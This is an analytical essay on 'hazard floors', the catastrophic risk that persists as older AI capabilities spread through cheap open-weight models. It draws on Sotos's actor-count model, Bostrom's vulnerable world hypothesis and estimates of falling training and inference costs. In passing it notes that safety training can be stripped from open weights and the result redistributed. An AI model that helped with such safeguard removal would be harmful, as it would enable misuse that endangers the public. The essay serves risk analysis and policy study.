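# Irreducible hazard floors from the spread of older AI capabilities

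## What a hazard floor is and how it changes total risk

A hazard floor is a level below which the total yearly risk of an AI catastrophe does not fall, whatever the leading AI companies do with their own models. The idea matters for a common kind of safety plan, which tolerates some risk of catastrophe in the next few years and requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, to reduce it every year. The hazard-floor argument is that these companies control only part of the risk. An ability that only one company's model has today later becomes cheap and appears in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The danger from that ability then no longer depends on how carefully the first developer behaves.

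### Hazard rates, ceilings and cumulative risk

The hazard rate is the probability per year that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Life insurers use the same quantity when they calculate a yearly death rate for eighty-year-olds, which covers only people who have reached eighty. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe over a whole period. If the hazard rates over that period sum to H, the cumulative risk is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month over a year. The twelve months sum to 0.12, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. It is slightly below 12% because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has occurred earlier. The difference hardly matters for small sums, since a sum of 0.02 gives a cumulative risk of 1.98%.

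Authors define "catastrophe" differently. Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counts anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), count only extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. The same arithmetic applies to each definition, but a yearly risk figure for one can't be used for another.

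An annual risk ceiling is the highest level of catastrophic risk that a policy allows in a given year. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes a similar limit, but sets it monthly and for each company. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would forecast each company's risk for a coming period, and each company would have to stay under, for example, 1% existential risk a month. The group concedes that this is enormous compared with the American aviation standard, which allows one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the hazard would sum to 36 percentage points in a year, or a 30% chance of catastrophe. A ceiling that high can only be temporary and would have to be lowered.

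If a society's annual risk starts at 1% and halves every year (1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on), the yearly risks never sum to more than 2%, however long the schedule runs. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a mathematical paper on how anything from a hard drive to a civilisation might last for ever, measures such sequences in "years at risk", the number of years at the starting risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite sequence. For a hazard that is multiplied by b each year, this equals 1/(1 − b). Here b is one half, which gives two years at risk, so following the schedule for ever is as dangerous as spending two years at 1% and then facing no risk at all.

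### The part that frontier developers do not control

That result holds only if frontier models are the sole source of hazard. Gan's model has this feature. One regulated lab produces all the hazard in it, and safety research builds up knowledge that scales the hazard down. In his main scenario the final model's unprotected hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so the lab needs some 5.8 halvings, and with enough productive research it gets them. The hazard-floor argument adds a second term:

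total hazard in a year = hazard from frontier models + hazard from capabilities that have already spread

A lab's safety research can make the first term arbitrarily small without affecting the second. The argument that the second term stays above zero has four premises.

1. The cost of any fixed capability falls. Chips give more computation per dollar and training methods need less of it, so more and more actors can afford a given level of performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call this the access effect. The same improvements let the biggest spenders train still better models, so they can keep their lead, but the lead does not take the older capability out of anyone else's hands.

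2. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, once they are public. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* this is a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined actor can keep a private copy or find one hosted elsewhere. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists what the developer loses for good: monitoring, filters on harmful requests, the power to ban users. Training a model to refuse such requests does travel with the weights, but whoever holds them can often undo it easily.

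3. Some of the people who gain access intend harm or are careless. Bostrom calls the most extreme of them the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves. Lack of skill holds back fewer of them than one might expect. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then simply download it. Carelessness needs no villain at all: retraining a model on harmless data can wear its safeguards away by accident.

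4. Defences are incomplete. Measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or rehearsing the response to a cyberattack do exist, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes society's efforts of this kind as "uneven and largely untested".

If all four premises hold, every year carries some hazard that no frontier developer can remove by behaving well, though the premises do not determine its size. They are not equally secure. It is close to a plain fact that weights cannot be recovered once they have spread. The third premise is safe as a statement about human beings, but its importance depends on numbers nobody has measured, since a minute chance per person matters only when enough people have access. Most of the dispute is about the fourth. A floor lasts only if defences continue to have gaps, or if new capabilities keep arriving to replace the ones that defenders have dealt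 with. Pilz and colleagues think some fields can avoid a lasting floor, because the owners of the strongest models can find and fix weaknesses before people use weaker models to exploit them. They doubt that this works in biotechnology, where attack may have a large advantage over defence.

### A worked example

Adding a constant floor of 0.1% a year, an illustrative figure and not an estimate, to the schedule of halving ceilings would contribute ten percentage points of hazard over a century. The ceilings allow another two points, so the total would be twelve, the same 0.12 as in Gan's example. Cumulative risk would then be about 11%, compared with 2% under the schedule alone.

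The annual ceilings are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and, in the fifth year, 0.0625%, which is below the floor. From that year on, society exceeds its ceiling even if frontier developers add no risk. If they had added none from the first day, the century's total risk would be only slightly lower, at 9.5%.

The ceiling fails in different ways depending on what it covers. A ceiling on total risk, as in this example, requires something that the people subject to it cannot achieve. Under a ceiling on each company's own contribution, as in the AI Futures Project's proposal, every company can pass every assessment while total risk is well above the sum of what the assessors approved. The Project recognizes part of this problem, noting that rivals can steal a company's model or train their own on its outputs, and that assessments with a short horizon account poorly for such side effects.

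Gan, following Bostrom, separates step hazard, which comes from advancing to a stronger model, from state hazard, which comes from having a model of a given strength in the world and builds up every month. Pausing frontier development removes step hazard for as long as the pause lasts. It does not help with the hazard floor, which is state hazard from capabilities already in circulation and keeps building up during the pause.

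### Constant floors and declining floors

The risk in the example is serious over a century, and over much longer periods a catastrophe becomes almost certain. With a floor of 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through n years without a catastrophe is at most 0.999^n, which is about one half after 700 years, 37% after a thousand, and roughly 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand. Any other constant floor above zero also drives this chance toward zero, faster if the floor is higher and more slowly if it is lower.

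Progress on other risks cannot make up for a hazard floor. Eubanks shows this with data backups. In the example, each hard drive has a 50% chance of surviving the year, and the owner starts with one and adds an independent copy every year, replacing any that fail. The data then has about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is also a constant yearly chance, however small, that an event destroys all the copies at once, the chance of the data lasting forever is zero.

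Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that the chance of never having a catastrophe is above zero if and only if the hazard declines fast enough that its sum over the whole future is finite. The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this in his book *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*. At a steady risk of 1% per century, humanity lasts another hundred centuries on average. If the 1% shrinks by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is better than 90%.

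The table applies this to the worked example. In every row except the third, frontier developers use their full allowance under the halving ceilings, and the floor is added to that.

| Case | Cumulative risk, 100 years | 1,000 years | Without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Constant floor of 0.1% a year | 11.3% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Constant floor, no frontier hazard | 9.5% | 63.2% | 100% |
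| Floor starts at 0.1%, halves every 50 years | 7.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Floor starts at 0.1%, halves every 10 years | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.4% |

A floor that halves every ten years adds about 1.5 points of hazard in total, less than the ceilings allow the frontier developers. If the hazard instead falls in proportion to 1/n, where n counts the years, its sum is infinite and catastrophe is still certain eventually, though a floor that began at 0.1% and fell this way would add only about 1.4 points in its first million years. The essay *Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains that an early cut in hazard improves later survival more than an equal cut made later. For example, halving the constant floor after ten years saves 4.5 points over the century, and halving it after fifty saves 2.5.

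Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to hope that a floor would decline by itself. Richer societies have more to lose and can more easily afford precautions, so under sensible policy the hazard may first rise with technology and then fall. Their models also show that survival can depend on a small difference in how fast technology raises the hazard. In one model, safety measures improve with the square of time while technology pushes the hazard up as time to the power k. With the same safety effort, survival is possible if k is below one but has zero probability if k is above one. They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that people have mostly asserted such a turning point without defending it.

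The long-run result also deserves some suspicion. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, calculates that a permanent "risk floor" of 1 in 10,000 a year implies a chance of about 10^-43 of surviving another million years. The commenter rightly takes this as a reason to distrust the model, which treats the floor as known and fixed for ever. If we put even odds on a constant floor of 0.1% a year and on no floor at all, the chance of surviving ten thousand years is about 49%, nearly all of it from the case with no floor. The eventual doom is therefore poor evidence for anything, but the ten points over a century depend on much weaker assumptions.

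### Irreducible for whom

People who call such a hazard "irreducible" may mean that no single developer can reduce it, that all frontier developers together can't, or that no one can.

A single company can remove only its own contribution to the hazard, and Anthropic's safety policy has come to reflect this. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate part for recommendations to the whole industry. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, one recommendation is that developers whose models reach certain levels of capability should present a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to press for these measures but does not commit to carrying them out alone, as it did for some of them in earlier versions of the policy. A binding rule for every frontier developer could still remove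 this sort of hazard, even though one company cannot.

Under the opening definition, a hazard floor is risk that frontier developers cannot reduce, even by acting together. If they all stopped work tomorrow, the model copies already downloaded would still run. But they can affect future floors. The capabilities in general circulation in five years will include some that only frontier developers have now, or have yet to build, and what they decline to build or release cannot spread from them. The definition also applies only to frontier developers, and others can still reduce the risk. Software companies can repair the flaws that attackers use, laboratories can refuse dangerous orders, and governments can do much more than either.

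Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." He still thinks a vulnerability can close, either because protection becomes affordable or because technology regresses and the dangerous act becomes infeasible again. The world is permanently vulnerable only if neither happens. Even then, he thinks much stronger policing and global governance could prevent the actual catastrophe, though many people would refuse to accept the drawbacks.

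The four premises support the claim about frontier developers, but the proof that the probability of survival tends to zero depends on the claim about everyone, for all time. Getting from the first claim to the second requires a separate argument that defences will always be inadequate, which is the hardest step.

### Only the hazard that AI adds

Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what the same actors could do without it. Suppose a set of would-be attackers has a 0.15% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe with widely available AI, and would have had a 0.05% chance with only textbooks, search engines and ordinary software. The hazard from the spread of AI capabilities is then 0.1% a year. The other 0.05% would exist without AI, so it should not be counted as an effect of AI's spread. Defenders also download open-weight models, and any hazard they remove by using them should be subtracted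 from the total.

How much risk a release adds depends on what it is compared with. Tse and colleagues, whose framework is partly the work of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, hold that a release adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheaply available elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it can hide the combined effect of many. If each of ten successive releases adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly hazard, measured against the one before, none looks alarming, but together they add 0.1 percentage points, the entire floor in the worked example. Tse and colleagues make this point, as does the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Comparison with competitors has a similar flaw. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* explains that a company can easily misjudge a rival's model or safeguards, and so relax its own precautions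 in the false belief that total risk stays the same. The size of a floor should therefore be measured against a world without AI.

Measuring against that world is hard. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) designed a procedure for doing so with open-weight models, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, works out the risk that exists without open models, examines the defences that exist without them, looks at the evidence for added risk, assesses how hard that risk is to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. In March 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to existing research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons and found it insufficient to establish how large the marginal risk was. Two years later, AISI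 recorded some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability since its tests began.

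## Sotos's model of many actors who could each cause a catastrophe

The height of a hazard floor depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe and how likely each of them is to do it. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos built a model from only these two quantities. He observes that very few people have had the power to end civilisation until now, and that biotechnology may give it to thousands or millions. His subject is genetic engineering, but the same arithmetic works for any dangerous ability that spreads to many people.

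### The formula

Let E be the number of actors who could each end civilisation, and P the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. One actor refrains for a year with probability 1 − P. If the actors decide independently, all of them refrain with probability (1 − P)^E, and civilisation gets through y years with probability

S(y) = (1 − P)^(Ey)

For small P, S(y) is very nearly e^(−EPy), so the hazard rate is E × P. Setting S(y) to one half gives the median survival time, ln 2/(EP), or about 0.7/(EP) years. Because only the product matters, having ten times as many actors, each a tenth as dangerous, leaves the hazard rate unchanged.

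Sotos estimated E at 179,765, the number of authors with five or more papers on genetic techniques in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. He had no comparable source for P, so he tried a range of values. The table uses his estimate of E. In the last column, E doubles every ten years, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| P, per actor per year | Hazard per year (E × P) | Cumulative risk, 100 years | Median survival, constant E | Median survival, E doubling every ten years |
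|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 18% | over 99.9% | 3.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 83% | 39 years | 19 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.18% | 16% | 390 years | 48 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.018% | 1.8% | 3,900 years | 81 years |

The floor of 0.1% a year in the earlier worked example would require a P of about 1 in 180 million. But most of E × P is not risk added by AI, because the biologists in Sotos's model acquired their skills without it.

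Sotos also considers a growing E. If E is constant, cutting P to a tenth makes the median ten times longer, but if E doubles every decade, the same cut eventually adds only about 33 years, the time E takes to grow tenfold. Falling costs are the main reason to expect such growth for AI.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed the idea of a growing E as a half-joking "Moore's Law for Mad Science". According to Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?*, the law is that "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every 18 months. Taken literally, this would make E grow very fast. On a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 250,000 of the world's eight billion people score above 160, which is not far from Sotos's E. If the minimum started at 160, it would fall to 150 after fifteen years, and 3.4 million people would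 meet it. After thirty years, 31 million would. The curve is unreliable that far from the average, and the bottleneck may be something other than intelligence. A commenter on the security blog Schneier on Security (2015) expected to be able to find out how to build a nuclear bomb but not to get the materials.

### Cooper's model and the empty sky

The mathematician Joshua Cooper had made a similar argument a few years earlier in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He proposed that any species that reaches space will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetics, and will then die out when some individual designs a pathogen that kills everyone. He meant this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many places for life.

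Sotos summarises Cooper's model as 10 billion people, a probability of 10^-7 a year and a mean survival of 8,000 years. Those figures can't be used directly in Sotos's formula. If 10^-7 is each person's yearly chance of launching an attack, there are a thousand attacks a year, and civilisation would last about nine hours on average if every attack succeeded. A mean of 8,000 years requires that only one attack in eight million be fatal. Sotos uses the same P with a much smaller E, assumes every attack succeeds, and gets a mean of 56 years. Cooper's civilisation lasts longer despite having far more attackers because nearly all of their attacks fail.

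Sotos, too, applied his model to the Fermi paradox. In the 2019 journal version, he calculates that only one civilisation in 10^24 (one half multiplied by itself 80 times) would remain after 80 times the median survival time. That would be enough to serve as the "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents lifeless matter from producing civilisations that spread visibly through space.

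Sotos's calculation works only if nearly every civilisation faces much the same hazard. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence, and that a process that destroyed 99% of civilisations would explain little. If one civilisation in a hundred had a thousandth of the usual hazard, nearly 1% of all civilisations would still exist after Sotos's 80 medians. The 2018 paper's main result is that, once scientists treat their uncertainty about the origins of life and intelligence properly, it was never very unlikely that humanity would be alone. An empty sky is then no reason for pessimism about human survival, and any evidence that E × P is dangerously high has to come from Earth. The astronomer Carl Sagan had already called such despair "quite premature" in 1978 (quoted in Nielsen 2023).

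### Skills, success and independence

Sotos assumes that each of his 179,765 authors has the full set of skills and that every attempt succeeds. Both assumptions raise the estimated risk. Someone who has published five papers on genetic techniques is competent at a particular kind of laboratory work, but may not be able to design, produce and spread something able to end civilisation, since a specialist in one of these tasks may know little about the others. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, the hazard is E × P × s. At s = 1%, every median in the constant-E column becomes a hundred times longer.

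The count also misses some people, because technicians rarely write five papers and many industrial scientists publish nothing. Still, it probably overstates how many individuals could do the whole job alone today. An AI system that competently guided a specialist through unfamiliar steps would make it less unrealistic to assume that each counted author could. This is one way AI could raise a biological hazard without teaching anyone genetics from scratch.

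The assumption that actors are independent is harder to judge. People who plan mass killing often work in groups, and if the 180,000 authors in Sotos's model always acted in teams of ten, there would be only about 18,000 actors. For a given P per team, the medians would be ten times longer. Attempts may also cluster in some years. At the same average rate, clustering improves the odds of survival, because civilisation can end only once and further attempts in a fatal year make no difference.

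Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would put the option on everyone's mind and lead more people to take it. Failed or limited attacks also provoke defences. He notes that control over access to dangerous pathogens became more important after the anthrax letters of 2001, and American institutions now have to vet the staff who handle these pathogens. The assumption that P is constant leaves out both imitation and defence, which is tolerable over a decade but hard to believe over 3,900 years.

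### How often capable people have tried

There is little evidence of groups intending to cause a catastrophe. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. No non-state group is known to have possessed a nuclear weapon. These two cases show that some people with money and followers want such weapons, but two is very few given how many groups have had grievances and funds.

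People with intent but little skill are easier to find. Combating Terrorism Center's *The Biohacker* describes a Texas actress who pleaded guilty in 2013 to sending letters that the Center counts as an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The Center takes this as proof that people without scientific training can carry out such attacks. That is true of the legal category, but a few dangerous letters are far less destructive than the act in Sotos's model. Malicious hacking is also a poor guide to P. Bostrom mentions extortionists who disabled a city's services, and hackers who cause economic damage out of ideology or curiosity, but he assumes that far fewer people would use or threaten to use a nuclear weapon. P presumably falls as the act becomes more terrible, so it can't be inferred from the rate of lesser crimes.

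The absence of a catastrophe so far only weakly constrains P. Suppose that all 179,765 authors had been fully capable for the past twenty years. That would make 3.6 million actor-years without a disaster, which rules out only values of P above about 1 in 1.2 million at 95% confidence. The lower three rows of the table, with medians from 39 to 3,900 years, remain consistent with this record. If most of the authors were never fully capable, the record rules out even less. Carefully counting attempts, including failed ones, would narrow the range of P much faster than waiting to see whether a catastrophe occurs.

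Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to his "apocalyptic residual" and can't be deterred. To convert that share of the population to a yearly rate, we can assume that each such person would act once in a forty-year career. One in a million would then correspond to a P of 1 in 40 million, and with Sotos's E the median would be about 150 years. Bostrom offers no count of people or cases to support his figure, so it is an informed guess.

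Even a good estimate of P for the whole population might not apply to the people who have the ability. Biologists train for years among colleagues who might notice something wrong, and a person who wants to commit mass murder may lack the patience for that training. If so, P is lower among trained biologists than among people in general. Software that supplied the ability without the training would remove this filter, and the newcomers to E could be more dangerous on average than the people already in it. The filter is imperfect, since a determined group can set out to acquire the skills, as Aum did.

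### Unequal actors and an uncertain P

Sotos remarks that variation in P lowers survival. He is right when the variation is among actors. If two actors each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Give one of them 20% and the other zero, and it is 80%. For any set of actors with individual probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and average p̄,

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_E) ≤ (1 − p̄)^E

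because the logarithm of 1 − p is a concave function. With small probabilities the effect is slight. Even if a single person carried the whole 18% hazard of the table's top row, the median would fall only from 3.9 years to 3.5. Inequality matters more for prevention. If most of the hazard comes from a handful of people, stopping them is worth more than making everyone else slightly less dangerous.

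Uncertainty about a P that all actors share has the opposite effect. As a function of P, the survival probability (1 − P)^(Ey) is convex, so

average of (1 − P)^(Ey) ≥ (1 − average P)^(Ey)

If the four rows of the table are equally likely, the average chance of surviving a century is 50%. Averaging the four values of P first gives 1 in 3.6 million, and putting that into the formula gives a chance of 0.7%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the two lowest values, under which a century is fairly safe. A single "best estimate" of P can therefore make the outlook seem far worse than the evidence warrants, though not knowing P doesn't itself make anyone safer. Each year without a catastrophe after an ability has truly spread is a reason to favour the lower values.

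### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The idea that technology could make civilisation's destruction likely is older than either model. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces it to a speech the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Bostrom gave it a precise form with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes".

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world where it needs only glass, a metal object and a battery. In this scenario, Szilard wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would find it anyway. A government that believes him might close the physics departments, but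 the expelled students would start guessing at the reason. After a few cities are destroyed, the state confiscates glass and batteries, raids homes and shoots people for possessing the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing grave crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some people belong to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be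 confident that it is false.

Bostrom's account includes the damage from each act, which Sotos's model leaves out. Someone with a home-made hydrogen bomb can destroy one city, so ending civilisation would take hundreds of such people, though they needn't know of one another. If a bomb of a few kilotons took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years. Sotos's formula covers only cases like the last, where one success is enough. It also leaves out dangers that don't depend on rare malicious actors, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to the state that strikes first, or pollution from billions of ordinary people.

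### Remedies and replies

Bostrom considers four possible solutions: restricting technology, changing people's motives, much stronger policing and effective global governance. He dismisses a general halt to invention but favours slowing particularly dangerous work and speeding up protective work, so that defences arrive before the dangers or soon after them.

Bostrom expects little from changing motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5% or 10%. He doesn't know how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation, and his guesses span several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of such people therefore helps only if the number required lies in the narrow band between the old number and the new one. In Sotos's model, halving P halves the hazard and doubles the median survival time, but uncertainty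 about P similarly limits how much this lowers the overall risk. If the table's four values are equally likely, halving all of them lowers the risk over a century from 50% to 42%, a reduction of about a sixth.

The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom's extreme illustration of preventive policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and sends anything suspicious to human officers. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. In Sotos's model, it would leave E unchanged and lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. It would require global governance to cover every country, because a single state that opted out could shelter a fatal attempt.

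The proposal is more troubling because the system would have to exist before a dangerous discovery. It would take years to build, and the discovery might leave only days to respond. Bostrom suggests building it and leaving most of it switched off, but admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He concludes only that the vulnerable world hypothesis is a reason to do this, not that the world should. His more modest suggestions include background checks for some laboratory staff and licensing for amateur genetic engineers.

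Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had not yet seen a data series showing small groups becoming more destructive over time, whether with guns, germs or computers. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapons' lethality and found a steep rise up to the hydrogen bomb. But nuclear weapons were as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage small actors do.

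This is a serious objection to the claim that E is already rising steeply for mass killing. It is weaker against Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns inventions that may not exist yet. Cost figures can also mislead. A reader of the post replied that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. Similarly, someone who downloads an open-weight model pays nothing towards its training.

Hanson also complains that Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government without looking as hard for unfamiliar harms, and doubts that policy designed around extreme, unlikely cases turns out well. Bostrom lists some of the harms, including a world government that falls into bad hands and permits no alternative, but leaves it to others to weigh them against the benefits.

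In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković wants to avoid mass surveillance. His first proposal is to map possible technologies, like a game's "tech tree", so that researchers can find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. An attacker could also use a detailed map to find those branches, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can create danger in this way.

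Ćirković also proposes shrinking the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarian movements and deradicalising their followers. His main illustration is Ye Wenjie, the scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel isn't evidence of how many real people follow that path. But if repression produces some of those who want to destroy civilisation, a surveillance state could raise P while lowering the chance that any one attempt succeeds, so the hazard could rise or fall.

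## The falling cost of training and running a fixed capability

In Sotos's formula, the hazard grows with the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. For AI, that number depends partly on price. Only a few companies and governments can afford a capability that costs $100 million to reproduce, but hundreds of millions of people could afford one that costs $1,000. The first premise of the hazard-floor argument is that the price of a given capability falls from the first figure towards the second, and researchers have tried to measure how fast.

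### How money turns into performance

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. Money buys computation, or "compute", which researchers count in arithmetic operations, and compute produces performance. If i is the money spent on training, b the number of operations it buys and p the resulting performance, then

b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is hardware price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Both rise over time as chips and training methods improve. Performance means a directly measurable quantity, such as accuracy on a test set. It rises smoothly, but a capability such as writing working code may appear abruptly when performance passes some threshold.

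A rise in either function has two effects. The access effect makes a given performance cheaper, and the performance effect lets the same money buy more performance. Pilz and colleagues illustrate both with a large AI company, a medium-sized firm and an individual, whose budgets never change. At first none of them can train a model with some Capability X. Improvements allow the large company to train one, then the firm and finally the individual. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that nobody else has. New dangers should therefore usually appear first at the biggest spenders. Some specialised models are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year.

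Historical figures suggest that the cost of training a model to a fixed capability fell three- to fourfold a year. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. Separate measurements give nearly the same rate. The compute that AI chips deliver per dollar doubled about every two years, and the compute needed for that accuracy halved every nine months, which together make a 3.6-fold fall each year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

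### How fast training is getting cheaper

For language models, the contribution of algorithms to falling costs is much less certain than that of hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses annual improvements of 1.3-fold for hardware and threefold for algorithms. The algorithmic figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. The study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and considers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

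*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with two others. The compute or cost needed for a fixed result halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months, respectively. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is for running models, not training them.

Ho now thinks progress is faster. His best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) is that the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

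One difficulty in measuring the rate is that models soon get nearly full marks on any given test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale, using the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the test's difficulty, α a measure of how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The common scale makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, and so to estimate how much less compute a given capability needs each year. Their main estimate was sixfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold across families of models.

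The highest estimates come from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher distinguishes progress at the frontier from catch-up, which is how quickly others reach an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up is the relevant quantity for a hazard floor. For each of a series of scores on a composite index, Scher selected the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line through them. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average. The individual estimates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and some rested on only two or three models.

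A critic in the comments argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Scher removed them and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold. The critic conceded the point but still considered the method unreliable. Even so, the critic forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026, and Scher thought this quite likely.

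At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates progress at 1.6-fold a year. This estimate holds training data and model size fixed, so it leaves out two of the main ways later developers save compute. Ho's tenfold figure is a reasonable central estimate for catch-up, but the evidence for it is weak because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and some train their models to do well on particular tests. Ho also acknowledges a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that the growth rate in one of Ho's own papers could be up to nine times too high.

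### The price of running a model

Someone who already has a model's weights pays only to run it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how this price changes for a fixed test score. They collected the lowest available prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that each model read and wrote during a test. They then fitted

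log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where small gains are hard to achieve. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a constant score. The main results cover only models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones.

| Test | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
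| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software result is based on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall. On the science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

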